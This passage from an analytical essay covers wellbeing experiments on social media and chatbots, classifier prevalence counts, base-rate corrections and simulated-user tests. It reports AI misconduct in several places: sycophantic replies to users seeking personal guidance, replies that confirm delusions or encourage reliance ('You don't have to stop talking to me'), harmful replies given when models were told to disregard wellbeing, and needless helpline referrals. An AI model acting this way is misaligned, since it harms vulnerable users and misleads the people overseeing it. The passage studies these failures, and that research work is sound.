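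Meta says it ended the study because its method was flawed, according to HackerNoon. The company says the pilot failed to overcome participants' expectations, meaning that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better once they stopped using it.

This criticism of the pilot is fair, because people know when they have left Facebook, and someone who has read for years that it damages mental health may report an improvement because they expect one. A week is also short, and small experiments of that length have produced very different results. In the earlier studies that Allcott and colleagues collected, a week without Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations among 151 people, while a week without social media improved it by 0.47 among 140 people.

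But expectation effects are a poor reason to stop the research. Researchers can reduce them by having the control group take a short break too, as Meta staff helped do in the election experiment that same year. They can also ask people beforehand what they expect and check whether those who expect no benefit improve anyway. Researchers in the 2018 experiment looked for signs that participants were giving the answers they thought were wanted, and found none. If Meta believed the pilot was flawed, it could have run a better one or published the result along with its objections.

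Still, the Mercury documents are weak evidence that Facebook does serious harm. They are better evidence of how Meta handled an unwelcome finding. The election experiment gives a much better estimate of Facebook's average effect on adults, and that effect was small. Meta did allow the experiment's results on emotional state to be published, although they did not appear until 2025.

### Project Daisy

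Companies can also test a change to a product without asking anyone to stop using it. Instagram did this with Project Daisy, which hid like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. Instagram wanted to make posting less stressful, especially for teenagers. Staff also wanted to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing", according to leaked documents described in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard discussion paper.

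Instagram measured revenue, advert clicks, use and users' attitudes to likes. Revenue fell by 1.0 percent (±0.9) and advert clicks by 0.9 percent. Teenagers and users overall engaged less. Likes became less important to people. Some testers described benefits for themselves and others, but they also found it harder to spot popular posts.

These benefits did not show up in broader measures. A 2020 slide for Zuckerberg stated, "We didn’t observe movements in overall well-being measures", according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced by Screenagers, a website about children and screens. Hiding likes may have done little for wellbeing, or the broad measures may have been too insensitive to detect a small improvement, as they often are for changes to a feed. The test may also have understated the benefit, because a teenager whose like counts are hidden from only some viewers can still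 worry about what the others see. Chatbot companies rarely have this problem, because one user's version seldom affects another user's conversations.

Instagram's researchers called the decision "a judgment call" and tentatively recommended release, partly because policymakers, journalists and academics liked the idea. They advised against release on Facebook, where older users cared little about likes. Teenagers there had responded much as they did on Instagram, but made up only about 5 percent of Facebook's users.

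Instagram planned to release the change in March 2020 but did not. A later document discusses blocking it for failing to meet commercial targets, including revenue. Fortune (2021) reported that Instagram instead began testing a choice between hiding and showing the counts in April 2021, and that Mosseri said some people had found hidden counts helpful while others still wanted to see them. The version released that May left the counts visible unless users changed a setting.

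The Harvard paper objects that many teenagers who would have benefited from hidden like counts would never change the setting. Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* is more favorable, arguing that rigid policies for everyone make people miserable. Giving people a choice is reasonable when their preferences differ, but Instagram could not assume that an optional setting few people use would produce the same results as hiding counts for everyone.

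### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published the best-known early trial of a chatbot's effects on wellbeing in March 2025. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three conversation types (a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal topic each day, or any topic). This made nine groups, all of which used the chatbot.

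The experiment measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The researchers registered their main questions about voice and topic in advance, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper that also analyses real ChatGPT conversations. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. The experiment had no comparison group that did not use a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

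People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This held after adjusting for their scores at the start, but it is still a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone having a bad month might talk to ChatGPT for longer and grow lonelier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The trial also included little of what most people would call heavy use. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was under 28, whereas the young man who talked to Noah did so for several hours.

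Adjusting for time spent can make even a comparison between randomly assigned groups misleading. People assigned to either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, but only after the researchers made this adjustment. The voices also changed how much time people spent, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Suppose a warm voice makes each minute more comforting but also keeps people talking longer, and the longer conversations make them lonelier. Comparing people who talked for the same time would show only the comfort. A company deciding whether to release the voice needs to know its total effect, including the effect of the extra time.

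The researchers also took their baseline measures of dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so adjusting for those measures partly removes any effect that appeared in that week.

### Varying how friendly the model is

A more informative trial came from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) created five versions of Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. This let the researchers test different levels of friendliness, much as a drug trial tests different doses.

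The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the model and to either emotional or political conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished.

At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, as people came to like the relationship-seeking versions slightly less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A company running a short A/B test on ratings would therefore overestimate how much users would like the relationship-seeking model a month later.

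The results for attachment were different. People assigned to the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more interested in future AI companionship. Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects, and the researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level of friendliness. But some of the increase in sadness over the month came in the final week, possibly because participants were about to lose access.

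About 23 percent of participants grew to like the model less but became sadder when conversations ended, a pattern the researchers treated as a possible sign of dependency. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 assigned to friendly rather than formal versions. For friendly versions that discussed emotional topics, it was one extra person for every 11, compared with formal versions that discussed politics. These estimates depend on trends in a few weekly ratings and are not diagnoses.

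The estimated average effect of the friendly versions on emotional health was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which is consistent with at most a small effect over a month. People assigned to emotional conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to political ones. Comparison with a separate group that had only one conversation suggests that political talk may have helped people more than emotional talk hurt them, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

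### Flattery, and two weeks without AI

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. The researchers assigned each person to a sycophantic model, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. People in the AI groups discussed personal matters with their model every other day.

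People who used the sycophantic model ended up less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people who used the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, so a metric that counted hours with friends would have missed the change. They also became almost as willing to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. In a separate experiment, 54.6 percent of participants chose to continue with the sycophantic model after trying all three models.

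Ordinary practical use may affect people's social lives too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They assigned participants to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages.

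The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and participants met with more people in person. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Mood did not change. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the break ended, at 0.16 standard deviations, although fewer people answered that survey.

This is the most direct evidence that a general assistant can displace human contact, but it needs to be replicated. The researchers planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found. Dropout was also uneven, with 86 percent of the long-break group completing the final survey against 74 percent of the control group. A reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Participants' expectations could have influenced their answers, as Meta said of Mercury, though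 people who simply expected to feel better would probably have reported a better mood too.

The trial also casts some doubt on the link between heavy use and loneliness. The heaviest users did not gain the most from stopping, as they should have if time with a chatbot steadily made people lonelier. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could have hidden a real difference between heavy and light users.

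Trials that introduced people to chatbots have mostly found little average effect. In one, 183 people either talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reported that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness and that the word games were more habit-forming. In another, 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reported that only those who texted a person became less lonely.

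*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75 percent of people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they later followed its advice. Their wellbeing was no better in the long run than that of people who had chatted about casual subjects. Purpose-built products may do more good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports small gains on some measures in a six-week trial of Flourish among American college students. Flourish is the wellness app that used no manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit.

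Several of these trials include both results from random assignment and correlations, and press reports often treat the two alike. The table separates them for four of the trials.

| Trial | Randomly assigned | Effect of the assignment | Correlation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Small differences, after adjusting for time spent | Longer daily use went with more loneliness and dependence |
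| Kirk and colleagues | Friendliness, topic and memory | Friendlier models increased attachment but did not change emotional health | People sadder to end conversations wanted more AI companionship later |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | Sycophancy lowered satisfaction with human contact | People who felt almost as understood by AI as by other people were less satisfied |
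| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | The longer break slightly reduced loneliness | People who socialised more after a week were less lonely at the end |

All of these trials are too small to measure the rarest harms. A trial the size of Kirk's would include about two cases of a harm that affects one user in 1,000, so a company needs other measures for psychosis and suicidal crises.

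### How a company could make such experiments routine

A chatbot company can avoid much of the expectation problem Meta described. Users in an A/B test usually don't know which version they have, so they have little reason to expect one group to feel better than the other. The company can also test the versions it plans to release, at full length and on its own users, which outside researchers can rarely do.

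The simplest step is to add wellbeing questions to existing tests. The company would survey a random sample of users before the test starts and survey the same people again some weeks later, whichever version they were given and even if they had stopped using it. The questions should come by email or a separate form, because users might give more favorable answers to a more flattering version of the chatbot if it asked them itself.

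For an average score, the number of answers needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and the other numbers mean the same as in the earlier formula. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers per group. If one person in ten replies, the company must invite about 63,000 people to each group. A small company that gets 1,000 answers per group could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 or more. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers can roughly halve the number of answers needed if the two sets correlate at about 0.7.

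Two weeks is too short to detect many of these effects, so the company also needs holdout groups. If OpenAI randomly kept one in 1,000 of its current users on an older model for six months, the group would contain more than a million people.

A company that withholds an entire new model from some users must keep running the old one, and some of those users will get annoyed and switch to a competitor. The older model may also be more harmful, so the holdout group must still receive urgent safety fixes. A narrower holdout is often better. The company could withhold only memory, voice or notifications from a random group, which costs less and shows which feature caused a change. It should count all users in the group it first assigned them to, even if they leave. Otherwise, a version that drove away its unhappiest users would seem to have made people happier.

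Showing break reminders to a random subset of users can help settle whether time with a chatbot is itself harmful. OpenAI introduced such reminders during long sessions in August 2025. Suppose a company shows them to a random half of its users, and the reminders cut average use from 30 minutes a day to 27 and reduce loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations. If the reminders affect loneliness only by reducing time with the chatbot, and each minute has the same effect, giving up all 30 minutes would reduce loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations.

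Both assumptions could fail. A reminder might make someone feel cared for, or ashamed, without changing how long they talk. Detecting an effect of 0.01 would also take about 157,000 answers per group. A company would learn more from testing stronger prompts, or from showing them only to people who had used the chatbot for several hours a day before the test.

A large company can afford to run these experiments. In the 2020 election experiment, the researchers offered participants about $2.1 million for staying away. Surveys inside an A/B test require no such payments, though they take staff time and may lose some users' goodwill. Running them on every minor update would be wasteful, so a company could reserve them for new models and for changes to personality, memory, voice or notifications.

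Ethics is a more serious objection. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts it showed to about 690,000 people, to find out whether this would affect the emotions in their own posts. It did not ask for their specific consent, and the study caused an outcry when it was published in 2014. But avoiding research on users' emotions would not protect them, because a company that tests a new chatbot personality exposes people to its effect on their mood whether or not it measures that effect.

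The form of consent should depend on the risk. If the company has good reason to think both versions are safe, a clear general notice and an optional survey may be enough. A trial that deliberately makes a model more emotionally intense needs explicit consent, an independent ethics review and a rule for stopping early. A pilot can also reveal problems before the main trial. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested personalised relationship advice at Google DeepMind, starting with a pilot of 119 people. They saw the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations and changed its instructions before recruiting 992 people for the main trial. At the end, they told participants which version they had used and let them have their data deleted.

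Before a trial starts, a company should also write down the main outcome, the trial's length, and what it will do if the result is bad or the method is flawed. Meta's explanation for ending Mercury would have been much easier to believe had it committed in advance to a second, better-designed trial if participants' expectations biased the first.

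## Measures taken from conversations, real and simulated

Experiments with a few thousand people are too small to count psychosis or suicidal crises, but chatbot companies hold far more evidence in their users' conversations. For example, people tell a chatbot that it is their only friend, or ask it whether the neighbours are spying on them. Staff could read only a tiny fraction of these conversations, and most users would not want them to. Companies therefore have language models label the conversations, then count the labels. They also test new models on simulated conversations, which can reveal bad replies before users see them.

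### From a category to a rate

Staff first choose a category, such as emotional reliance, and write a rubric that defines it. In an example from Anthropic, a user with vague symptoms worries about having a rare disease. If Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, the conversation scores "none" for its potential to distort the user's view of reality. If Claude confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats, the conversation scores "severe".

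A classifier then applies the rubric. Sharma and colleagues used a small, cheap model to remove irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a larger one to rate the rest. The larger model used four levels, from none to severe, to rate the risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their decisions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* also used two layers. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem problems and dependence. A positive result from any of these triggered narrower checks, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey" or "sweetie".

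Working in layers saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion, but conversations the first layer misses never reach the second. Sharma and colleagues found that their first layer, a small model, kept almost 90 percent of the conversations it should have kept, so their published rates are probably a little low.

People then label a sample by hand, and the company compares their labels with the classifier's. In the same study, more than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. To count severe cases, a company needs to know what share of them its classifier catches and how many of its "severe" labels are wrong.

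The hand-labelled sample may also be unrepresentative. For Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), staff checked their classifiers on conversations that users had agreed to share through the feedback button. This protects other users' privacy, but someone who believes Claude has uncovered a conspiracy against them may not want to share that conversation with a company.

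Finally, the company divides its count by the number of messages, conversations or users active in a week, and one of these rates can rise while another stays the same. If people start having twice as many conversations, more users will have at least one flagged conversation each week, even if the share of flagged conversations doesn't change. A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. A rate of 0.15 percent could mean the same users every week, or different users each week, who would add up to 7.8 percent over a year.

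Long conversations can inflate the count too. If a classifier checks each message separately and wrongly flags one in 200, a ten-message conversation has a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag, and a 200-message conversation has a 63 percent chance. Heavy users would look more troubled because they write more. The OpenAI and MIT researchers acknowledge this bias in their message-by-message method. They had the classifiers judge each conversation as a whole for real ChatGPT traffic.

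### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

The OpenAI and MIT analysis ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, starting in late 2024. It covered only English conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. Power users triggered the classifiers more often, in some cases more than twice as often.

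The differences among power users were larger still. Of the about 6,000 the researchers studied closely, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, but a small number triggered it in more than half. Over time, most people's rates stayed flat or fell, while a few people showed emotional signs more and more often.

The analysis also checked the labels against a survey of about 400 power users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the labels measure what they are supposed to, although respondents had chosen to fill in a pop-up questionnaire. The results don't describe ChatGPT as a whole. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations.

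OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those rates came to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the figures substantially.

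The shares of messages were lower, at 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania, 0.05 percent for suicide and 0.03 percent for attachment. The two suicide figures also differ in scope, since the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

These rates reflect who uses ChatGPT more than how it affects them, since any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. OpenAI is more clearly responsible for how the chatbot replies to them. It estimated that an update in October 2025 made replies that fell short of its standards 65 percent less common in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and about 80 percent less common in those showing emotional reliance. But OpenAI gave only the relative reductions, so readers can't tell whether such replies fell from 10 percent to 3.5 percent,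 for example, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional use of Claude classed 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional, a category that included coaching and advice about other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. Users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic found this reassuring, but it is weak evidence that users weren't harmed, because someone whose delusion Claude had just confirmed might also sound happier. The study didn't examine delusions or measure dependence.

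Sharma and colleagues did look for delusions. According to figures reported by The Decoder, about one Claude conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, one in 2,100 to replace their moral judgement, and one in 6,000 to take over their decisions. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their own values. Many had sent a message that Claude wrote and later regretted it. Both figures are minimums because few users return to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out.

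User ratings caught only some of these harms. People who had adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, while people who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave far fewer. A company that relied on ratings could find advice that people regret, but it would count conversations that led to false beliefs as successes.

The most recent of these studies is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Staff took one conversation from each of about 639,000 users in March and April 2026 and found that in 6 percent of them the user was asking what to do in their personal life. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user had pushed back.

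| Study | What the classifier counted | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Emotional conversations | 2.9% | Conversations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Possible heightened attachment | 0.15% | Weekly users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% | Conversations |
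| Anthropic, 2026 | Sycophantic replies | 9% | Conversations seeking personal guidance |

The last figure is much larger than the others mostly because its denominator is smaller. Nine percent of the guidance conversations is about 0.5 percent of the whole sample. The 25 percent rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations comes to less than 0.2 percent of the sample.

The studies can't be combined into a trend. The "personal guidance" category from 2026 includes questions about careers and money, so comparing its share with the 2025 share of "emotional" conversations doesn't show that personal use of Claude doubled. The rates also don't show whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT, because the companies counted different signs in different units, and the products attract different people.

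Even within one company, comparisons over time are difficult. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues studied a year of rated conversations, which it keeps for longer. Moderate and severe risks became more common in these conversations, especially around June 2025. Claude may have become riskier, but vulnerable people may also have started leaving more ratings. Changes to a classifier's rubric also complicate comparisons, so a company could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months after each change.

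### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier that is right about almost everyone can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that some harm affects 0.15 percent of users, and that a classifier flags 90 percent of affected users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

Among a million users, 1,500 are affected and the classifier flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. That makes 11,335 flagged users, or about 1.13 percent of the total, and only about 12 percent of them are affected. A company that published the raw count would report more than seven times the true number of affected users. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

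If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the count:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the calculation is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335 ÷ 0.89 = 0.0015, which is the original 0.15 percent.

The formula is exact, but the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the company believes the specificity is 99 percent and the true value is 99.1, the corrected rate comes out at 0.04 percent. If the true value is 98.9, the corrected rate comes out at 0.26 percent. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 hand-labelled cases of unaffected users, far more than most companies would ask clinicians to read.

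Checking only the people the classifier flags takes much less work. If clinicians review a random 1,000 of them and confirm 119, the company can estimate that 11.9 percent of flagged users are affected. Because the classifier flags 1.13 percent of users, that is 0.135 percent of all users, with a margin of error of about 0.02 points. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90 percent to allow for missed cases brings the estimate back to 0.15 percent. Sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the company has to find affected users whom the classifier missed. It could look for them among people who complained, contacted support or reported a problem in a survey.

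False alarms also hide changes in the true rate. If the true rate doubled to 0.30 percent, the flagged rate would rise only from 1.13 to 1.27 percent. Someone watching a chart of raw flags would see an increase of about an eighth and might blame it on a busy week.

### How far clinicians agree

All these corrections depend on someone knowing the right answer. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' replies to users in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

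Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two clinicians each call half the replies undesirable at random, they will agree 50 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 74 percent gives a kappa of 0.48. If each calls only a fifth undesirable, they will agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and the same 74 percent gives a kappa of 0.19. The percentages alone don't show how good the agreement was.

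The clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies and did not diagnose its users, so their agreement is little evidence that the 0.07 percent rate for psychosis or mania is accurate. To check that rate, clinicians would have to decide independently which users showed signs of either condition. A company could have three clinicians label each case, then publish one rate for cases that all three confirm and another for cases that at least one confirms. A large gap between the two rates would show readers that the result depends heavily on the definition used.

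The size of an improvement also depends on who judges it. The table compares three estimates of how much less often the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave undesirable replies.

| Area | AI grader, difficult test conversations | Real conversations | Clinicians, difficult conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
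| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The first column is calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published. For emotional reliance, for example, the pass rate rose from 50 to 97 percent, so failures fell from 50 to 3 percent. Part of the gap may be due to different baselines, since the clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, while the baseline for the other two columns is the August version of GPT-5. Another likely reason is that OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its performance. By Goodhart's law, a model trained to follow a guide will tend to improve more on tests based on that guide than in a psychiatrist's assessment.

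### Tests with simulated users

Counts of real conversations come too late to protect the first people who use a bad model. Simulated users let a company look for harmful replies before release and test the model on rare situations hundreds of times.

A tester writes a persona with a history, an opening message and instructions for what to reveal during the conversation. A person or another language model then plays the persona for several turns, adapting to the chatbot's replies. Clinicians or an AI judge score the transcript against a rubric, which might cover whether the chatbot noticed the danger, asked a useful question and suggested other people to talk to. Because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, the tester should run each persona more than once.

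Scores depend heavily on the length of the test conversation. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56 percent of scenarios with several turns. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 98.6 and 86 percent. A company that tested only single messages would have seen hardly any difference between the two models. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) also found that strong results on single messages hid failures in longer conversations.

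Anthropic also tested its models by giving them the first part of a real conversation that had already gone wrong and asking them to continue it. This test is harder because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time. In older conversations where Claude might have been sycophantic, it changed course only 10 percent of the time. But in a test where one Claude model played the user and another judged the transcript, Opus 4.5 was far less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. Anthropic could truthfully have published either sycophancy result alone, but the two would have given readers opposite impressions.

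Outsiders have built similar tests. In Spiral-Bench, which developer Sam Paech released in 2025, a language model plays a suggestible user for 20 turns while a judge looks for replies that feed a delusion or push back against it. VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, uses simulated users to test how chatbots handle suicide risk. HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, compares the same models under different instructions. Most of the models it tested in 2025 gave harmful replies when instructed to disregard users' wellbeing.

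The HumaneBench result is a reason to test the finished product. Outsiders often test models through the developer interface, which lets their software send messages straight to the model. People who use the app also get the company's own instructions, memory of past conversations, safety filters and sometimes a different model. Companies also leave out parts of the product in their own tests. Anthropic, for example, ran its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's usual instructions, to see the model's underlying tendencies. This is useful for engineers, but the results may be better or worse than what users experience.

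### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports on tests of the product itself. In the summer of 2026, testers sent about 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT from teen accounts. They repeated the exercise after OpenAI introduced a version with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17 that August.

The mental health part used 390 different prompts. Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a referral to a professional. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, 33 percent of replies to those 201 prompts named a crisis line before the launch, and 23 percent did afterward. The share offering any resource fell from 77 to 74 percent, and the share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent.

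The fall in crisis lines, about 20 prompts, is probably real, but the fall in resources of any kind, about six prompts, could be chance. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be responsible for either fall. Common Sense Media acknowledges this possibility and that it didn't measure how closely its reviewers agreed.

Counting mentions of crisis lines is only a proxy for measuring the quality of replies. The clinical reviewers thought much of what ChatGPT told teenagers after the launch was sound, and in some areas better than before. But ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one. If a company rewarded every mention of a helpline, its chatbot would score well by adding one to every reply, and teenagers might stop reading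 these referrals. Reviewers also noticed that ChatGPT asked far fewer safety questions after the launch. Almost every reply to the 201 serious prompts had previously contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint right now, but only 13 percent did afterwards.

The testers found some problems only because they used real accounts. In one test, a tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. Deep into the conversation, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. OpenAI has used such answers to train its models, so a psychotic user's choice could help train the next model, and the company would have no reason to count it differently from anyone else's.

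Testers also opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on them for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Parents did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI may be waiting for repeated signs to avoid false alarms. That would be a reasonable response to the base-rate problem, but a teenager's first disclosure might then not trigger an alert.

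Like general chatbots, some AI therapy apps have problems. Researchers working with Stanford psychiatrists held more than 3,100 exchanges with five of these apps for Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), and rated one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk. But when the organisation tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures prompted a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Faster alerts are therefore possible, at least for a smaller service whose users expect them.

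### Emotional reliance in system cards

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before a release. It published the results the next month in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model.

In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies 94.5 percent of the time, down from 98.6 percent for the version it replaced. OpenAI called this a "slight regression", though the share of unacceptable replies rose nearly fourfold, from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so unacceptable replies would be far rarer in ordinary use.

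The company also measured undesirable replies during A/B tests with real users. For GPT-5.1 Instant, these tests also pointed to worse performance on emotional reliance, but the evidence was weak because such replies are rare and the tests were small. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons for longer, the score on the difficult conversations fell from 81.2 to 78.5 percent, while the A/B test showed a statistically strong improvement. Both results could be right, because the difficult conversations are usually very long and already contain bad replies from older models. A new model could handle ordinary conversations better and still be worse at repairing one that has gone wrong.

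Scores from different cards are hard to compare. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50 percent on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October card and 68.8 percent in the November card. The model presumably hadn't changed, so the test conversations or the grader probably had. Comparing the old model's October score with a new model's November score would therefore overstate the progress. OpenAI avoided this in the November card by scoring the old and new models together.

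In August 2026 OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18, in a card that also covers mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September and reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six teen categories, including emotional reliance. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on Astra without the product's other safeguards and warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens during the same weeks and found that it still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that their other friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The organisation didn't publish which model gave that reply, so the reply doesn't contradict the card, but it shows why parents shouldn't treat a better score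 as proof that the problem is solved.

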